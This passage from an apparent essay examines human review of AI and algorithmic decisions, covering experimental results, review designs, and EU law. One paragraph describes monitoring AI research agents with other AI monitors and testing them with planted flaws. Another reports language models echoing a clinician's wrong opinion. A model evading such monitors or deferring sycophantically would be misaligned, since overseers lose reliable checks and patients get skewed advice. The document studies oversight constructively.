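Even a perfect sorting method would not settle what the reviewer should do with a hard case. If one reviewer decides it alone and nobody records why, the outcome depends on who was on duty. That didn't happen with the Pakistani post because the dispute went to people with the authority to interpret the rule. Meta must also consider applying the Board's decision to identical posts in similar contexts, so one ruling can settle many later cases, and software can help find them.

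Hard cases also show where the rule itself needs to change. When the Pakistani outlet posted its video, the exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat appeared only in Meta's internal guidelines, so the outlet could not have read the rule that protected it. Applying the exception to individual posts would not have fixed this. Meta later added the exception to its public policy, as the Board had recommended in another case.

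Appeals can add facts as well as values. A user can explain that a quotation was a joke or that a supposed insult is a nickname among friends. A model could use such explanations too, but false ones could mislead either a model or a person. Appeals also leave out users who don't know that they can complain or don't think it is worth the effort.

Models may come to help with all of this work. They can already suggest wording for a rule, and with enough past rulings they could try to predict the Board's next one. A good prediction would be useful to Meta's staff, but, as with the bank managers' ratings, it would not show that the decision is right or when the Board should depart from its own precedents. If people keep the task of deciding when to depart from precedent, it will be because users and the public accept their authority to change the rules, whether or not they apply them better than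 a model.

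## Which forms of review use what people can add?

An organisation that wants a reviewer's facts, corrections or values has to decide which cases the reviewer sees, what appears on the screen and when, and whose overrides count. Each design below addresses a different weakness of review, and each has a drawback.

| Design | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides some cases alone and people decide the rest | People make mistakes where the model does better alone | Nobody sees the model's confident errors |
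| The reviewer decides before seeing the model's output | The output replaces the reviewer's own examination | Time, and a first answer may be hard to give up |
| The reviewer sees a probability, not a recommendation | A recommendation contains someone else's threshold | Reviewers have to weigh probabilities correctly |
| The reviewer sees the model's reasons | Reviewers can't tell which outputs are wrong | Reading time, and wrong reasons can persuade |
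| Reviewers learn how past cases turned out | They don't know where they or the model fail | Outcomes come late or never |
| Managers plant test cases | Nobody knows how closely reviewers check | Reviewers' time, and plants cover only known kinds of error |
| Only some reviewers or case types allow overrides | Many overrides do more harm than good | Useful facts from everyone else go to waste |
| An accountable body sets thresholds in advance | The outcome depends on who is on duty | Fixed rules fit unusual cases badly |

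### Predicting how a design will perform

Trying every combination of these designs would take far too many experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to predict the results of many designs from one experiment. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.)

The method needs a calibrated AI, meaning that about 70% of the statements to which it gives a 70% chance of being true are in fact true. Let x be the probability that a person sees, and let V(x) be the share of such cases that people get right. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If a person who sees x can do better than that, the case should go to the person. The best achievable accuracy at each x is therefore:

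max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

V also predicts what happens when people see less information. Suppose half the cases have a probability of 40% and half have 70%, and people learn only that the average is 55%. Their predicted accuracy is V(0.55). If V curves upwards, this is lower than the average of V(0.4) and V(0.7), so hiding the individual probabilities lowers accuracy. If V curves downwards, perhaps because precise predictions make people lazy, hiding them raises accuracy.

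All this requires one strong assumption, that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, and not on the wording or on which other cases the AI handles alone. If this holds, researchers can measure V once, by showing people every prediction, and then calculate how untested designs would perform.

### Five ways to check a fact

The researchers tested the method by asking 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and earned more for accurate answers. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, could search the web, and learned the right answer after responding. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone.

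These totals are similar, but the results differed greatly between cases. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 50% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. Because V curved upwards, the recommendation under this method was to let the AI decide the confident cases and have people decide the rest after seeing the AI's exact probability.

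About 2,000 new participants then tried five designs. In the second design below, the AI also kept slightly more of the cases.

| Design | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people get no prediction for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
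| People decide everything and see one of three risk levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. People without AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. So the assumption is not quite true even here, and it could fail badly where people and the AI share more information, as the radiologists did with their image classifier. A hospital would need to run its own second stage before trusting such predictions.

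Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than using the AI alone or showing people its predictions for every case. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the gain came from how the cases were divided. The chest X-ray experiment and the Swedish screening trial also supported dividing cases, though they used different rules.

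Fact-checkers who had to judge every statement gained 3.5 points of accuracy from seeing the AI's predictions, and would have gained more if they had relied on them more. They didn't mostly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting undue distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. For the radiologists, the same kind of analysis had pointed to distrust of the AI instead. Training everyone to trust the model more would therefore not address these fact-checkers' main problem.

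The researchers also used V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone is right 86.4% of the time. Under the best division of cases, people would handle 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Nobody has tested these predictions on new participants, and people may learn to follow a better model more closely. The model's true accuracy may also be higher than 86.4%, because 12 of a sample of 20 apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

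### When the model declines to answer

Dividing cases is harder when one case involves several questions. A system might answer some and leave the others to a doctor, who knows that it withheld an answer. Most simulations of this design assume that the doctor then decides as if there were no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, the same three causes of respiratory failure used in the earlier heat-map experiment. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the AI's prediction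 was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The conditions for which they saw predictions may also have come to mind more easily. For patients with respiratory failure, a missed treatment can be worse than an unnecessary one, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy could overlook the more serious problem.

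Missed treatments rose by about 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience or training may therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the experiment was too small to compare the groups reliably. A real system would do worse in one respect, because it would lack information about which of its predictions were wrong.

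### Thinking first

People in medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

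Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers grouped these three designs together and found no significant differences between them.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
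| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first recovered less than half of the performance they lost to wrong AI suggestions, and it did not significantly improve overall results. The averages imply that people who had to think first did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best from wrong suggestions. People who enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit more, so the method may help least the reviewers who need it most. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a researcher suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate the extra effort, while ordinary users tend to abandon a system that requires it.

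A newer experiment better isolates the order of the steps. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers in China. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the AI advice was misleading. In one scenario, a quiet pupil took notes and finished every task, but the misleading advice treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement.

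When the advice was misleading, trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. If those differences are exact, answering first improves accuracy overall whenever the advice is wrong more than about 6% of the time, because it gains 16 points on bad advice and loses only 1 on good advice. But the confidence interval for good advice includes a loss of about 12 points, and with a loss that large, the advice would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether answering first helps when a model is nearly always right.

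The "right" answers also came from a panel of seven experts who had helped select the scenarios, so the result may not hold in real classrooms. But it fits the earlier mammography findings, in which readers who saw a tool's marks seemed to search less for themselves.

A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's answer should probably also keep their own answer from the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 difficult medical cases, with and without a simulated clinician's opinion. When the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, the models omitted it more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some newer models hardly changed. A doctor who types "I think it is pneumonia" before asking for advice may get an answer that repeats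 this opinion but looks like a second one. A good opinion from the clinician raised the models' inclusion of the right diagnosis by 20.4 points, but this was also partly because the models repeated what the clinician had said.

### Probabilities and reasons

Showing reviewers a probability instead of a recommendation avoids passing on the threshold chosen by whoever wrote the recommendation. In the fact-checking experiment, three risk levels worked as well as the full range of probabilities, which suggests that the exact number may not matter much for accuracy. But the researchers presented those levels as probabilities, such as 24%, to keep the wording neutral. They did not test the word "reject", and accuracy alone would not show whether such a word had changed what reviewers care about. The best argument for probabilities is that, in Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' thresholds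 while the risk scores stayed the same.

Reviewers sometimes make better decisions when the AI gives them a simple recommendation instead of the full probability. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Dreyfuss and Hoong that found this in a setting where people knew nothing that the AI did not. Letting the AI decide alone would have led to even better decisions there, so the advantage of recommendations was greatest where reviewers had no facts to add.

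An AI's reasons help when a reviewer can check them against other information, such as the extra details about the borrower in the lending experiments. Showing the AI's work is not enough. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that set out its intermediate steps and supporting documents. They averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 70% for the AI alone. Partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user, may sometimes work better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them on finding the shortest path through a network and on correcting grammar, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to fill the gaps. In both tasks, however, a careful person can fully verify the answer, which a loan officer or a judge can't do.

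In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring instead proposes training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using. Reviewers who treat the model's output as independent evidence would then be less mistaken. Such a model might be less accurate on its own, so this only makes sense if a person will still take part in the decision.

### Learning from results

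Explanations may need feedback to be useful. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when they received explanations but no feedback (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they received both, they did 0.30 better, although the interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. Feedback may help because it teaches people which explanations go with wrong answers. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both, and those experiments may have differed from the others in many ways.

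Feedback can also fail when conditions seem ideal. The fact-checkers learned the right answer within seconds of each decision, yet they still overrated their own research and showed little sign of becoming more accurate over 30 or 40 statements. The doctors followed a useless classification of patients even though they saw every outcome. A few dozen cases may be too few to learn from, or people may need a summary such as "when you disagreed with the AI and felt certain, you were wrong 40% of the time".

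The selective labels problem also distorts the feedback reviewers get at work. Loan officers who learn which of their loans went bad, but not which applicants they refused would have repaid, will tend to become more cautious, even if they were already too cautious. A lender could correct this by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants and recording whether they repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

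### Planted cases and earned discretion

Airport screeners almost never get feedback from real bags, so their software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon or other threat to a real bag's X-ray image and tells them whether they spotted it. Seeing these pictures also keeps screeners expecting threats, which are otherwise rare. American medical laboratories likewise have to analyse samples whose contents only the examiners know.

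*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same for companies whose AI agents do much of the research while other AI systems monitor them and pass suspicious actions to people. The company would plant flaws, measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and time how long people take to fix the ones they find. According to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of those human reviewers. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command used hired testers instead.

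Such tests need many planted flaws. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. If the reviewer catches 70% of 200, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. It may be fairer to score a team over several months than to discipline one person over a bad week. The tests also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. Any planted flaw that a reviewer misses must never take effect.

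An organisation could also use good records to decide who may override the model. Among the bail judges described earlier, those who did better than the score in one half of their cases tended to do better in the other half, so skill is partly predictable. But short records are misleading here too. A reviewer whose overrides are no better than coin flips has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 of the first 20 right. If an organisation had 100 such reviewers and let everyone with that record override the model, it would wrongly choose about 13 of them. Judging overrides also requires knowing the outcomes, so the selective labels problem applies here as well.

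Restricting overrides by type of case needs less information about individuals. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer raised the number of right answers from the model's 900 to 910 by overriding it in 30 unusual cases and 20 ordinary ones. If the system had accepted only the overrides in unusual cases, the total would have been 918. The lending experiment with the slider provides some evidence for this approach, since people improved on the score only for private firms with little public data.

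In fact-checking, by contrast, tailoring the design to each participant's predicted skill would have added little. That may be because one rule already suited most people and the participants were all amateurs. A department with a few experts could gain more from tailoring. It would still need a way for everyone else to report facts, such as a customer's phone call, without being able to change the decision.

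### Thresholds with an exception

Some German banks already combine preset thresholds with review. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Counter staff can't change a green or red result. This lets the bank set its payoffs once, so officers with different attitudes to risk don't apply different payoffs to similar customers.

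The arrangement depends on employees asking for exceptions. One adviser told the researchers about a case involving parents on parental leave, who he would not have expected to qualify for a mortgage. A colleague called the case understandable and told him to process it manually. HIIG gives parental benefits as an example of an income change that algorithms can overlook. An adviser who knows about such a change has private information and can use it without deciding how much a default matters. But some employees did not know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were, so they may not know when to ask for an exception.

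HIIG reports no default or refusal rates, so we can't tell from the interviews whether analysts improve decisions in the yellow cases. The main advantage of setting a threshold in advance is that critics can find it and argue about it, which they can't do when it exists only in the habits of 50 loan officers. The threshold may still be a bad one. A bank answers mainly to its owners, so an applicant may have better reason to accept a threshold that a legislature or regulator has examined.

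### What does European law require?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

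Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person just clicks "approve". To avoid this, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, who was then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how the score was produced, SCHUFA disclosed only its general method. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that, on this view, the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because SCHUFA would not count as deciding and the lender could not explain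 the score.

The court thus looked at who determined the result, much as the economists do when they distinguish real from formal authority. It did not specify what counts as "strongly". A regulator would learn more from checking what reviewers can see, how long they have, and whether they catch planted errors than from counting overrides, because a careless lender could raise that count by reversing decisions at random.

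The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules for review. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

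These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will begin on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the act lists, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on judging AI output critically, and the European Commission's participants had read a warning that their AI could lead them to discriminate. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Regulators and standard-setters could use the delay to demand evidence that a particular form of oversight works, such as tests of whether overseers catch planted errors.

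### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks all of them rely on abilities that people have not shown. Officials often fail to recognise wrong outputs, override right ones, and do little better with explanations.

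The policy does harm by making it easier to adopt doubtful algorithms and to avoid blame for their errors. A government might hesitate to let such an algorithm decide who goes to jail. Once a rule requires a judge to check it, the same algorithm looks acceptable, although the check removes few of its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

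Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm. This moves the burden of proof from the official overseeing the algorithm to the institution. He does not conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised.

The premise that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Child-welfare workers resisted faulty scores, emergency doctors knew things that their risk score left out, and lenders with the right information corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But these successes depended on particular information and tasks, which is a reason to demand evidence for each system, as Green does. His argument is strongest against rules that treat a person's presence as evidence of control.

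Another reply is that the alternatives may be worse. If a flawed reviewer corrects even a few errors and introduces fewer, removing the reviewer makes the decisions worse. A government that drops the algorithm may return to unaided officials, who also make mistakes. A public review would have to compare the algorithm with a reviewer, the algorithm alone, and officials working without it.

The most important reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan may want to add facts, hear reasons and hold a named person responsible for the result. Article 22 protects some of this by giving people the right to human intervention and the right to contest a decision, and the EU's rule on moderation appeals has a similar aim. A fair hearing can matter to people even if it doesn't change the error rate, and an institution that has to give reasons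 may take more care over its rules.

This is a good case for having a person hear complaints, with the time to investigate and the power to reverse the decision. The case for having a clerk approve every output beforehand is much weaker, because the applicant never speaks to the clerk and the clerk may have no explanation to give. Whoever chose the model and set the threshold can also be held responsible, and they usually have more control over the results than the clerk does.

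But appeals have a serious weakness too, because many people never make one. If a system wrongly refuses 100 people and 5% of them appeal, the rate that Cigna expected for its denials, 95 errors remain even if every appeal succeeds. A routine reviewer who noticed only one error in ten would correct ten errors instead of five, including some that affect people who don't know their rights or can't face the paperwork.
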